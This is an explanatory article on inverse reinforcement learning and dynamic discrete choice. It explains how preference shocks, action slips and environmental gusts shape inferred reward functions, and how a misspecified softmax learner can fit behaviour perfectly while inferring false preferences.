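# Telling action noise from preferences when inferring reward functions from behaviour

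## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and three ways behaviour comes to look random

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine learning term for the problem of working out what an agent values from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Economists took up the same problem in the 1980s and call their models of it dynamic discrete choice (DDC). Real behaviour is never perfectly regular, so the learner (the person or program that draws the inference) has to decide how to interpret the irregularities.

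An agent on a five-by-five grid can step up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. On most walks it heads for the centre and stops there. Occasionally, from the cell just left of the centre, it ends up in the cell above and reaches the centre two steps late. It may have briefly wanted to go up, it may have meant to go right and slipped, or it may have gone right and been blown off course by the wind. The path is the same in all three cases. If the agent wanted to go up, the detour is evidence about its preferences, because it shows that the agent doesn't strongly dislike the upper cell. If it slipped, the detour is no evidence about its preferences, and if the wind moved it, the detour is evidence about the wind.

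*The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) compares estimators from the two fields using simulations on a grid of this kind. In one version, the reward per step is 1 in the centre cell, 0.95 in the cells immediately left and right of it, and −1 in the other 22 cells.

### States, actions and values

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (here the 25 cells), actions (the five moves), a reward function r(s, a), and transition probabilities p(s'|s, a), which give the chance of reaching each next state s' after taking action a in state s. On a calm grid these probabilities are all 0 or 1. For example, "right" moves the agent one cell to the right, and a step against the outer edge leaves it in place. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. O'Briant sets it at 0.95, so a reward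 14 steps ahead counts about half as much as the same reward now.

A policy, written π(a|s), is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. To choose well the agent needs more than r, because a step that pays badly now may lead somewhere good. The action value Q therefore adds the reward of an action now to the expected discounted reward that follows if the agent goes on choosing well:

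Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s'|s, a) V(s')

The sum runs over all next states s', and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in state s. Q and V are defined in terms of each other, but they still have a single solution, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. Applying the formula repeatedly to any initial guess for V shrinks the error by at least a factor of β each round, so every guess leads to that solution.

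The calm grid requires no iteration. An agent that stays in the centre forever collects 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ..., which sums to 20. From the cell just left of the centre, stepping right is worth 0.95 now plus 0.95 × 20 later, or 19.95. Staying put for one step and then going right is worth 19.90. Stepping up, down or left is worth 18.00, because each of these moves leads to a cell with a reward of −1 and delays arrival at the centre. Compared with stepping right, these moves reduce the agent's return by just under 2 units, and staying put for one step reduces it by about 0.05.

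Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function r, computes action values Q, and derives a policy from them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and dynamic discrete choice (DDC) methods instead infer r from observed states and actions, usually with the transition probabilities and discount factor known or estimated. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes the standard data set as a list of (state, action, next state) triples and points out that it contains no rewards. Sanghvi, Usami, Sharma and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021), treat IRL in machine learning and "structural parameter estimation" in econometrics as the same task.

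Machine-learning researchers and economists infer rewards for different purposes. Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), mention teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do if circumstances changed. Rawat and Rust's survey gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars very heavily for so long that its history offers almost no evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed what owners with those preferences would do under other tax rates. The survey also describes a machine-learning application to Google Maps, which estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend better routes.

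### Why every learner needs an account of randomness

An agent that knows its own rewards and has nothing hidden from the learner should hardly ever behave randomly. Suppose that in some state the best action is worth 19.95 and another is worth 18.00. Choosing randomly between them is worth a weighted average of the two, which is less than 19.95. Randomising is harmless only when two actions tie exactly, which Rawat and Rust treat as an exception.

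(Grids are a bit special here, since ties are common on them. Three routes lead from a corner to the centre by way of a side cell, all equally long and with the same payoffs, and an agent may take any of them without any noise being involved. The sidestep from the cell left of the centre is no such tie.)

So the theory predicts that two agents with the same rewards, in the same state, will do the same thing every time, ties aside. One contrary observation is enough to refute it, a problem econometricians call statistical degeneracy. An early example comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studied ten years of decisions by Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it. If mileage were the whole state of a bus, the best policy would be to replace every engine above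 a certain mileage and keep every engine below it. But the recorded replacements happened at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, so no single threshold fits them.

The usual fix at the time was to keep the model and add a random error to the choice it predicted. Rust objected that this is internally inconsistent, because it assumes both that the agent optimises and that the agent randomly departs from the optimum. Rust instead put the randomness inside the agent's problem, as part of the state that Zurcher could see and the statistician could not, such as what Zurcher had learned about an engine from twenty years of looking after buses. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (Rust, 1985) had already set out conditions under which the best decision is a fixed function of everything the agent sees, including what is hidden from the statistician. Under those conditions,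 Zurcher can follow a fixed rule and still look erratic to someone who sees only part of the state.

Rust's objection is strong against errors that the agent's own plan ignores, but it seems weaker against slips in general. Someone whose hand shakes can know this and allow for it. The shaking is then part of the transition probabilities under which that person optimises, and the inconsistency disappears. Rust's argument does show that the noise has to enter the decision problem somewhere, but where it enters is a factual question about the agent, so an assumption about it can be false.

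### Three recipes for a trajectory

It helps to write each account as a procedure that a computer could follow to produce a walk, one step at a time.

Preference shocks:

1. In state s, draw one random number for each available action. The agent sees these numbers and the learner does not.
2. Add each number to the Q of its action.
3. Take the action with the largest total.
4. Draw the next state from the transition probabilities for that action, and start again with fresh numbers.

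Action noise:

1. In state s, find the action with the largest Q.
2. With a fixed probability, carry it out.
3. Otherwise, draw an action at random, whatever the actions are worth, and carry that out.
4. Draw the next state from the transition probabilities for the action carried out.

Disturbance:

1. In state s, find the action with the largest Q.
2. Carry it out, always.
3. Let the environment choose the next state. Mostly this is the state to which the action normally leads; sometimes a gust puts the agent elsewhere.

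In O'Briant's version of the first recipe, the shocks are five independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The version with action noise has a "wind coefficient" of 0.7, the probability that the intended action goes ahead. In the remaining 30 per cent of steps, the agent picks one of the five actions at random, with equal chances. Because one in five of these random picks is the intended action, the agent takes the intended action 76 per cent of the time and each of the other four 6 per cent of the time.

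The shock recipe yields a neat formula if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right. The chance that an action comes out on top is then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a')/σ)

where the sum runs over all actions a' available in s. Machine learners call this rule softmax; economists call it the multinomial logit. The noise scale σ is the size of the shocks. As σ falls towards zero the agent settles on the best action, and as it grows the agent comes close to choosing blindly.

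One complication is that an agent of this kind knows it will draw shocks tomorrow too, and that it will be able to take advantage of them. Its V(s) is therefore no longer the largest Q but the average of the largest total, which for Gumbel shocks centred on zero works out at σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). Leaving that refinement aside and keeping the calm-grid values, the two recipes give these chances in the cell just left of the centre:

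| Action | Q on the calm grid | Chance with preference shocks (σ = 1) | Chance with action noise (wind coefficient 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, to the centre | 19.95 | 42% | 76% |
| Stay | 19.90 | 40% | 6% |
| Up | 18.00 | 6% | 6% |
| Down | 18.00 | 6% | 6% |
| Left | 18.00 | 6% | 6% |

A learner who looked only at sidesteps up, down and left could not tell the accounts apart. They differ in how often the agent stays put. Shocks often change the agent's choice when two actions are worth nearly the same, and seldom when their values are far apart. Staying put is worth nearly as much as moving on, so an agent with shocks does it almost as often. Slips don't depend on value, so one that loses a twentieth of a unit is exactly as common as one that loses two units.

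O'Briant's simulated walks show the same pattern. Fifty ten-step walks with shocks and fifty with wind look much alike on the grid, except in what the agent does after reaching the centre. With shocks, it wanders mostly left and right, where the payoff is nearly as good. With wind, it leaves the centre only when blown, and goes up and down as often as sideways.

Descriptions of the shock recipe differ on whether the odd action is a mistake. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, the shocks account for actions that are "seemingly" suboptimal, while in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) they accommodate suboptimality, without the qualifier. The first wording fits the mathematics better, because *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) defines the total reward for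 an action as r plus the shock. An agent that steps up because of a large shock is therefore better off at that moment by its own standards, whereas an agent that slips is worse off.

Machine learners often derive softmax without assuming shocks. They suppose that the agent likes to randomise, earning a bonus on top of r for the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Rawat and Rust find this psychologically odd, since it isn't clear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own policy. (They mention one rationale, in which entropy stands for the cost of gathering information about the options, but it covers only a single choice, not a sequence.) Kang proves that when their scales match, the two accounts imply the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so no number of recorded states and actions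 could tell them apart. What follows can therefore treat the entropy account and the shock recipe as one.

### Slips, gusts and what goes into the record

Slips and gusts come close to being the same thing too, though for another reason. Let b be the best action in state s, w the wind coefficient and n the number of actions. Under action noise the chance of landing in s' is

w p(s'|s, b) + ((1 − w)/n) Σ p(s'|s, a)

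with the sum over all n actions. Now suppose instead that the agent always carries out b, but that with probability 1 − w a gust moves it as if it had taken some random action. The chance of landing in s' is the same expression, term for term. If the agent's best action is also the same under both, the two processes generate the same sequences of cells with the same probabilities.

The literature does not always keep these sources of randomness distinct. O'Briant writes in one place that the agent selects among all actions with probability 0.3, and in another that a gust of wind blows the agent in a random direction. Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a code repository that reproduces Ng and Russell's original paper, summarises the paper's grid as giving each move a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. This could mean either that the agent stumbles or that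 the wind pushes it.

The distinction is real all the same, because it decides what somebody with a notebook would write down as the agent's action. The sidestep from the cell left of the centre comes out like this:

| Cause | Intended action | Executed action | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference shock | Up | Up | The cell above |
| Slip | Right | Up | The cell above |
| Gust | Right | Right | The cell above |

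A learner with both action columns could tell every case from every other. Learners seldom have both.

Intended actions are the hardest to observe because they are in the agent's head. They can be recorded when a machine relays the agent's commands and logs each one before anything goes wrong with it. For example, a robot-learning method called *DART* injects noise into a human supervisor's control of a robot during a demonstration, so that the supervisor has to show how to recover from errors. Since the experimenter adds the noise, they can, in principle, store the command both before and after it is added. A record of intended actions reveals preference shocks, because only a shock makes the agent want to go up. It can't distinguish a slip from a gust, since in both cases the agent meant to go right and went up, but this hardly matters for inferring the reward.

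But if there are no shocks, a record of intentions contains only the best action in each state, so it doesn't show whether the second-best action was nearly as good or disastrous. Rust noticed the same problem with buses. In the model without hidden information, Zurcher's behaviour could reveal only one threshold mileage, from which the statistician can estimate at most one parameter of the operating costs. With shocks in the model, the spread of replacements around the typical mileage becomes evidence about the other parameters.

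Most data sets record executed actions, which is also the natural reading of "action" in Kang's triples. The maintenance records that Zurcher supplied, for example, list what the workshop did to each bus and when. If a mechanic had once pulled the wrong engine, the records would show a replacement like any other. Gusts are visible in such records as mismatches between an action and where it led. With enough mismatches, the learner can estimate the transition probabilities and so account for gusts. But shocks and slips both appear as an agent that went up. No single entry can distinguish them, so the learner has to rely on patterns like those in the table of chances, such as whether departures that lose little reward are more common than those that lose a lot.

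The least informative record of behaviour lists only the agent's states. On a grid without wind, an observer can tell from each change of cell which action caused it. But an agent that stays in a corner may have chosen to stay or may have walked into either of two walls, so three different actions leave the same record. With wind, the observer can't be certain which action caused any move.

Some algorithms ignore the agent's actions even when they are recorded. One is the version O'Briant tests of the method from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It takes a discounted tally of the cells the agent visited and searches for a reward function under which a simulated agent would produce a similar tally. Rust's estimator, the nested fixed point algorithm, counts how often the agent took each action in each state. It starts with a trial reward function,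 solves for Q, computes how probable the observed choices would be, and revises the reward function to make them more probable. O'Briant runs both methods on the same simulated walks, but only Rust's estimator uses the actions.

Sometimes the learner can't observe the states with certainty. Shahryari (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning under noisy observations*, considers an intruder who hides near a patrolled perimeter and has to infer the patrolling robot's position from the sound of its movement. Such errors arise in the learner's observations rather than in the robot's behaviour, but they can look like any of the three causes, so a learner with poor instruments has to deal with them first.

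### What it would mean to recover the reward

"Recovering the reward" can mean three things of very different difficulty. The first is finding the exact values, which are 1, 0.95 and −1 for the three kinds of cell. The second is finding the values up to scale, so that 10, 9.5 and −10 would also be correct. The third is finding any reward function that leads to the same best policy. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would then be correct too, because on the calm grid an agent with those rewards takes the same routes to the centre and stays there.

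These three reward functions can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose we charge the agent 0.2 for every step it spends in the centre. With rewards of 1, 0.95 and −1, the centre is now worth 0.8 a step, so the agent moves next door permanently. With rewards ten times larger, the centre is worth 9.8 against 9.5, and the agent stays. It also stays with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A learner who knew only the best policy could not have predicted the response, and neither could one who knew the values only up to scale, unless it could express the charge in the agent's units. An economist predicting the effect of a tax faces the same problem.

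For other purposes the weakest sense is enough. Abbeel and Ng judge their method by how well the learner performs under the expert's unknown reward function, so a learner that behaves as well as the expert has succeeded, whatever numbers it has in mind. O’Briant's test is stricter. It rescales the estimates to run from −1 to 1 and compares them with the true payoffs, which asks for the values up to a scale and an added constant. (Adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice, because every action's value rises equally.)

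Whether a learner can get what it wants, in whichever sense, is partly a question of how much data it has. The more basic question is what would happen if it had unlimited data. A reward function is identified if unlimited data would fix it uniquely. It is partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set. The trouble shows up in a simple count. On the grid, a policy with five actions in each of 25 cells has four free probabilities per cell, since the five must add up to 1, which makes 100 numbers. A reward function with a separate value for every action in every cell has 125. A learner who knew the policy to the last decimal, and the transition probabilities and the discount factor as well, would still have more unknowns than equations. (One family of changes to the reward that leave the policy alone goes by the name of reward shaping.)

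The learner can supply the missing information with assumptions. O'Briant's three kinds of cell cut the unknowns from 125 to three. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* describes a common choice in economics, which is to fix the reward of one reference action in every state. For example, the reward for doing nothing might be set to zero. The same paper notes that some questions need no such assumption, because every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same answer. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can go unnoticed, because the estimated rewards reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly even though they differ from the true ones and may give wrong predictions once the environment changes.

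All of this assumes that the learner has the right model of the noise. A learner is misspecified if the process it assumes differs from the process that produced the data. This differs from partial identification, in which the model is right but the data leave several answers open. A misspecified learner may reach one definite answer, and more data will increase its confidence in that answer without bringing it closer to the truth. The nested fixed point algorithm, as O'Briant uses it, always assumes preference shocks. When the wind process generates the walks instead, the algorithm treats every stumble as a choice, and its estimate for the two cells beside the centre is near the wrong end of the scale.

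## What preference shocks reveal about the reward

Preference shocks help the learner infer the reward function if they are the only reason the agent looks erratic and the learner models them correctly. The agent then eventually takes every action, and it takes the better ones more often.

### From Gumbel shocks to softmax

The economist Daniel McFadden worked out the formula for one-off choices in 1973, and Rust's bus study extended it to sequences of choices. The derivation assumes that the shocks are independent, both across actions and from one step to the next, and that they follow a Gumbel distribution with the same noise scale σ. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel shape and the independence between steps restrictive, and say these assumptions are popular because they save computation. With normally distributed shocks like O'Briant's, the choice probabilities have no simple formula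 and a computer has to approximate them.

A Gumbel shock with mean zero stays below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/σ − γ)), where γ is about 0.577 and serves only to make the mean zero. The total for action a is Q(s, a) plus its shock, so it stays below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a))/σ − γ)). The shocks are independent, so the chance that every total stays below x is the product of these probabilities:

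exp(−exp(−x/σ − γ) Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ))

If we write V(s) for σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), the product becomes exp(−exp(−(x − V(s))/σ − γ)), which is the formula for a single action with V(s) in place of Q(s, a). The largest total therefore has the same distribution as V(s) plus one shock, and its average is V(s).

The choice probabilities take one more step. For a to win with a total of x, its own total must equal x and all the others must fall below x. The probability density of that event is

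(1/σ) exp(Q(s, a)/σ) exp(−x/σ − γ) × (the chance that every total stays below x)

Only the factor exp(Q(s, a)/σ) differs between actions. The probability of choosing an action is therefore proportional to that factor at every x, and so also overall, which is the softmax rule.

The winning total is therefore independent of which action won. It averages V(s) for every chosen action, so the shock behind a chosen action a averages V(s) − Q(s, a), which equals −σ log π(a|s). The agent seldom takes a poor action, and when it does, an unusually large shock has made up for its lower Q(s, a). In the cell just left of the centre, with σ = 1 and the calm-grid values, the shock averages 0.87 when the agent steps right and 2.82 when it steps up.

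The agent uses this V when it plans, so its action values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s'|s, a) σ log Σ exp(Q(s', a')/σ)

The outer sum is over next states s', and the inner sum is over the actions a' available in s'. The ordinary equation has the largest Q(s', a') in place of the logarithm term. Each equation has a single solution, which we call the soft Q for this equation and the ordinary Q for the ordinary one. The soft Q approaches the ordinary Q as σ falls to zero.

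Kang notes that, at σ = 1, the log-sum exceeds the largest value by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For five actions and any σ, this bound is 1.61σ. It is the most that choosing among shocks can add in one step, but the additions accumulate and, with β = 0.95, can reach 32σ over an endless walk. At σ = 1, this total is more than the 20 units the agent collects by staying in the centre forever.

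### Reading values off frequencies

Dividing the softmax formula for action a by the one for action b cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

σ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

This is the simplest case of what economists call the Hotz-Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. From the cell left of the centre, the chances of stepping right, staying put and stepping up are 42, 40 and 6 per cent. With σ = 1, the gap in Q on the calm grid between stepping right and staying put is the logarithm of 42/40, or 0.05, and the gap between stepping right and stepping up is the logarithm of 42/6, or 1.95. The learner can therefore infer from how often each action occurs that staying put is nearly as good as stepping right, and how much worse stepping up is.

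With limited data the estimates are much rougher. After 1,000 visits to the cell, the standard error is about 0.14 for the gap of 1.95 and about 0.07 for the gap of 0.05. That is enough to show that going up is a poor move, but not whether moving right beats staying put. The smaller gap would be two standard errors from zero only after nearly 8,000 visits. O'Briant's fifty ten-step walks contain 500 steps over the whole grid, far too few to invert cell by cell. Estimating three rewards for all 25 cells together is much more practical.

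Very bad actions are also hard to measure, because the agent rarely takes them. It takes an action that is 10σ worse than the best at most about once in 22,000 visits. If the action never appears in the record, the learner can conclude that it is a good deal worse than the best, but not how much worse.

Gaps in Q are not yet rewards, since Q mixes what an action pays now with what it leads to. Rearranging the definitions gives

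r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s'|s, a) V(s')

The learner can estimate the first term from action frequencies and the transition probabilities from recorded moves. It doesn't observe V, so it can recover the reward only up to reward shaping. An "anchor" action whose reward is known in every state would remove this ambiguity.

### The size of the noise is the unit of measurement

So far we have assumed that the learner is given σ. In practice it usually isn't, and it can't infer σ from the agent's choices. If we multiply every reward and the noise scale by the same positive number k, the soft Bellman equation still holds with every Q multiplied by k. Softmax depends only on Q/σ, so k cancels and every choice probability stays the same. For example, an agent with rewards of 1, 0.95 and −1 and a noise scale of 1 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 10, 9.5 and −10 and a noise scale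 of 10. The learner can find r/σ, but more data won't let it determine r and σ separately.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the same problem in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They call the noise scale "temperature", as machine learners usually do, and interpret it as a measure of how irrational the players are. A highly rational player in a low-stakes game then looks just like an irrational player in a high-stakes one. Their method first estimates the ratio of the reward weights to the temperature. It then assumes that the vector of reward weights has a known length, which they set to 1, and uses this to split the ratio. They prove that the answer is unique if the recorded play can distinguish the weights from one another and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. (Equal frequencies could mean that the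 player doesn't care or that the noise swamps everything.)

Virk and colleagues present this as recovering rewards and rationality jointly, which seems a bit overstated. The temperature estimate depends on the assumed length, and they show that if the assumed length is twice the true one, the estimated temperature is also twice the true one. But the relative sizes of the weights are still right. In a simulated game with 20 actions per side, the error in these sizes stayed low even when the assumed length was a tenth or ten times the true one. That is enough if the goal is only to learn which features of the game matter most.

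In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) infer a reward in one environment and use it to choose a policy in another. They set the first environment's temperature to 1 "without loss of generality" by measuring rewards in units of that temperature. But they also list the assumption that the temperature is known as a limitation, and warn that a wrong value may harm both the inferred reward and performance in the new environment.

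For one agent in one environment, the reward can be measured in any unit. The choice of unit matters when the learner has to combine the reward with something measured in another unit, such as a second temperature, a tax, or data from a noisier expert. If the learner assumes half the true noise scale σ, it halves every reward, which has the same effect in a new environment as doubling the temperature. When Hao and colleagues raised the target temperature from 0.2 to 0.4 in a simulator of sepsis treatment, the average probability of the best policy's most likely action fell from 56 to 39 per cent. An error of a factor of two in σ can therefore make a treatment policy considerably more random.

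*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats an expert with an unexpected temperature as an expert with the expected temperature and rescaled rewards. As the expert's noise approaches zero, the rescaled rewards grow without limit. The paper excludes fully deterministic experts from its framework, on the grounds that the randomness makes the reward identifiable.

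A known penalty would let us determine the noise scale, σ. Suppose we subtract 0.2 from the agent's reward for staying put, on this one step only. The logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "right" to the probability of "stay" then rises by 0.2/σ. A rise of 0.2 means that σ is 1, and a rise of 0.1 means that it is 2. Once we know σ, we can express all the rewards in the same units as the penalty.

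### Hidden shocks, a liking for randomness, or error

Hidden shocks are only one explanation of softmax behaviour. The agent might also like randomness for its own sake, or it might make errors, but less often when they would lose more reward. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model travel decisions, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that such interpretations of the same policy lead to different predictions when circumstances change.

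Kang's proof that hidden shocks and a liking for randomness lead to the same behaviour takes only a few steps. A liking for randomness is the assumption behind a popular machine-learning method, maximum causal entropy IRL. At each state the agent picks probabilities q(a) that maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) + σH(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) is the entropy

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase the total, so Q(s, a) − σ log q(a) must be the same for all actions. This makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is softmax again. Substituting these probabilities into the total gives σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), the same V as before. Both agents therefore solve the same soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

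Tran and colleagues credit this equivalence to a 2020 paper by Mai and Jaillet. In Kang's version, the shocks must average zero for the two sets of Q values to match exactly. With any other average, every Q value shifts by the same constant and the policy doesn't change.

The match is so close because the bonus one agent gets for being random equals what the other gains, on average, from picking actions with favourable shocks. When the second agent picks action a in state s, the shock to that action averages −σ log π(a|s). Averaging that over the agent's choices gives σ times the entropy of its policy, which is the first agent's bonus.

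An agent that makes errors is modelled differently. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir, starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function and updates it on the observed choices. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where α expresses how far the learner trusts the expert to choose well. This is softmax with α = 1/σ, but Q is the ordinary Q, so the agent plans as if it will always act perfectly, even though it sometimes makes errors.

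The difference shows up when some states offer more good options than others. Suppose one room has two doors, each worth q, and another room has a single door worth q. An agent that expects shocks values the first room at

σ log(2 exp(q/σ)) = q + σ ln 2

and the second at q. The extra σ ln 2, about 0.69σ, is the average benefit of being able to choose the door with the better shock. The error-maker takes the larger of q and q, which is q, and values the rooms equally.

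Suppose both agents are now in a corridor that leads to either room, with no penalty for walking and β = 0.95. The agent with shocks values the two-door room more by 0.95 × 0.69σ, or 0.66σ, and walks there 66 per cent of the time. The error-maker chooses each room half the time. A learner that mistakes the first agent for an error-maker will infer an extra reward of 0.66σ for walking to the two-door room. The opposite mistake produces a false reward of the same size for walking to the one-door room, because the learner expects the agent to choose the two-door room 66 per cent of the time, but it does so only 50 per cent of the time. In both cases the estimated reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly. At σ = 1 the false reward is about 13 times the true difference in reward between the centre of the grid and the cells beside it.

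The same calculation works for any problem. If two learners start from the same Q values, the one that assumes errors will infer a higher reward for action a than the one that assumes shocks. The difference is β times the average of −σ log π(best|s'), where "best" is the best action in the next state s'. It is never negative, and with five actions and β = 0.95 it is at most 1.53σ. The difference is harmless if it is the same everywhere, because it then adds a constant to all rewards, but it matters when the agent behaves almost predictably in some states and almost randomly in others.

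If the reward can take any value for every state and action, both learners can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so choices in a single environment can't show which learner is right. Restricting the reward can make it possible to tell. For example, a learner who knows in advance that the two walks have the same reward will take a 66 per cent share as evidence for shocks (or a liking for randomness) and a 50 per cent share as evidence for error.

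In a corner of the grid, an agent can stay put in three ways, by choosing to stay or by moving into either of the two walls. With an independent shock for each action, the model treats these as separate options and makes staying in the corner σ ln 3, or about 1.1σ, more attractive than if there were only one way to do it. It's hard to believe that anyone would value a corner for this reason. Transport researchers face a more realistic version of this problem, since two routes that share most of their roads are hardly separate options. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections, including models in which the shocks of overlapping routes are correlated. Without such a correction, some of what looks like the agent's taste for flexibility may come from how the researcher listed the actions.

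### What the agent gains from its choices

The three explanations also imply different levels of welfare for the agent. With hidden shocks, the agent receives r plus the shock, so its welfare includes both. Rawat and Rust show how to split Q into the part that comes from r and the part that comes from future shocks, so a learner can add up either part separately. If the agent likes randomness, the second part is the pleasure of being random, which we should count only if we accept that liking as a real preference. If the agent makes errors, there is no second part, and its welfare comes from r alone.

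In the cell left of the centre, the agent's choices have an average Q of 19.58, against 19.95 for always stepping right. These figures use σ = 1 and the calm-grid values, and hold everything after the current step fixed. If the agent makes errors, it loses an average of 0.37 per choice. If it has preference shocks, it gives up the same 0.37 but gains 1.24 from the shocks it picks, so it comes out 0.87 ahead. Forcing it to step right would therefore help it if it makes errors and hurt it if it has shocks.

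The same reversal can happen when we change what is on offer:

| Change | Agent with shocks, or with a liking for randomness | Agent that makes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Force the step right | −0.87 | +0.37 |
| Add a second action as good as the only one available | +0.69 | 0 |
| Add an action 1.95 worse than the only one available | +0.13 | −0.24 |

An extra option never hurts an agent with preference shocks, because the agent takes it only when a shock makes it worthwhile. An agent that makes errors will sometimes take a bad option by mistake, so it is better off without that option.

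How a paper computes V is a safer guide to which of these agents it describes than the word it uses for the noise. Randomness counts as a benefit to the agent if V is the log-sum, but not if V is the largest Q. Virk and colleagues, for example, call temperature a measure of bounded rationality, which suggests error. But in their equations for games played over many steps, a player's value includes a bonus for the entropy of its own play, so the players benefit from their randomness.

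Harold Zurcher's employer would have faced the same problem if it had considered replacing every engine at a fixed mileage instead of relying on his judgment. If his irregular decisions reflected what he knew about particular engines, the employer would have been making replacements without using that knowledge, and its costs would have risen, whereas it would have saved money if those decisions were errors.

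## How random slips turn into false preferences

A learner that assumes preference shocks infers preferences the agent never had if the agent's odd actions were really slips. Suppose an agent chooses once among five actions and nothing follows, so the value of each action is just its reward: 2 for A, 1.9 for B, and 0 for C, D and E.

| Action | True reward | Share with preference shocks (σ = 1) | Share with slips (wind coefficient 0.7) | Shortfall behind A that a softmax learner infers from the slips |
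|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 43% | 76% | – |
| B | 1.9 | 39% | 6% | 2.54 |
| C, D, E | 0 | 6% each | 6% each | 2.54 each |

The last column is the logarithm of 0.76/0.06, the ratio of shares from which a softmax learner with σ = 1 infers the value gap. The learner overstates the shortfall of C, D and E by about a quarter, which may not matter much. But it overstates B's shortfall by a factor of 25, so it rates B, which is almost as good as A, as low as the worst action.

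More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong estimate. After 1,000 choices by the slipping agent, the estimate for B has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true gap of 0.1 is 18 standard errors from the estimate.

With n actions and wind coefficient w, the inferred gap is

log(1 + nw/(1 − w))

and the rewards appear nowhere in it. An action a thousand units worse than A would also come out 2.54 worse. What does change the estimate is the agent's steadiness. With w = 0.9 the gap rises to 3.83, and with w = 0.5 it falls to 1.79, so a steadier hand looks like a stronger preference. Even the length of the menu matters, since ten actions instead of five would give 3.19.

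An agent can have both shocks and slips. Economists who study choice experiments call such a slip a tremble. Suppose the agent draws shocks, picks the action with the largest total, and then carries it out with wind coefficient 0.7. The shares become 36 per cent for A, 33 per cent for B and 10 per cent for each of the others. A softmax learner puts B 0.08 behind A, which is nearly right, but puts C only 1.28 behind instead of 2. Slips alone make a small gap look large, but when the agent also has shocks, they make large gaps look small.

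### A perfect fit to the wrong model

One might hope that a learner with the wrong model would at least fit the data badly. If the reward can take any value for every state and action, it won't. Set σ = 1 and consider the estimate

r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

where π is the observed policy and gives every action a positive probability. Guess that V is 0 in every state. Then Q(s, a) is log π(a|s) plus nothing, and the log-sum is log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, which confirms the guess. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so this is it, and softmax turns log π(a|s) back into π(a|s). The fit is exact. The argument uses neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor, and it doesn't matter what produced π.

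Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It belongs to a larger family of rewards. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves in its supplement that a given policy and any chosen value function v correspond to a reward. The formula for this reward is the earlier one for r in terms of log π(a|s) and V, with v in place of V. Setting v = 0 and σ = 1 gives the log-policy estimate.

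For the slipping agent, the log-policy estimate is −0.27 for A and −2.81 for each of the others. These numbers predict the agent's choices as well as any model could, including choices the learner held back for testing. Cross-validation, the standard way to catch a bad model in machine learning, therefore detects no problem.

If preference shocks of scale 1 did generate the data, the same formula holds with the agent's own V. The estimate is then the true reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. This is a case of reward shaping, and the softmax policy would stay the same if any other function of the state replaced V. The estimated rewards are wrong, but the error has a known form, and an anchor action would correct it.

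When an agent slips, no choice of V makes the log-policy estimate a shaped version of the true reward, except by coincidence. If one did, a softmax agent with the true reward would behave exactly like the slipping agent. But in the five-action example, the softmax agent would choose B 39 per cent of the time, while the slipping agent chooses it 6 per cent of the time. The estimate retains only one fact about the reward, which is which action is best in each state.

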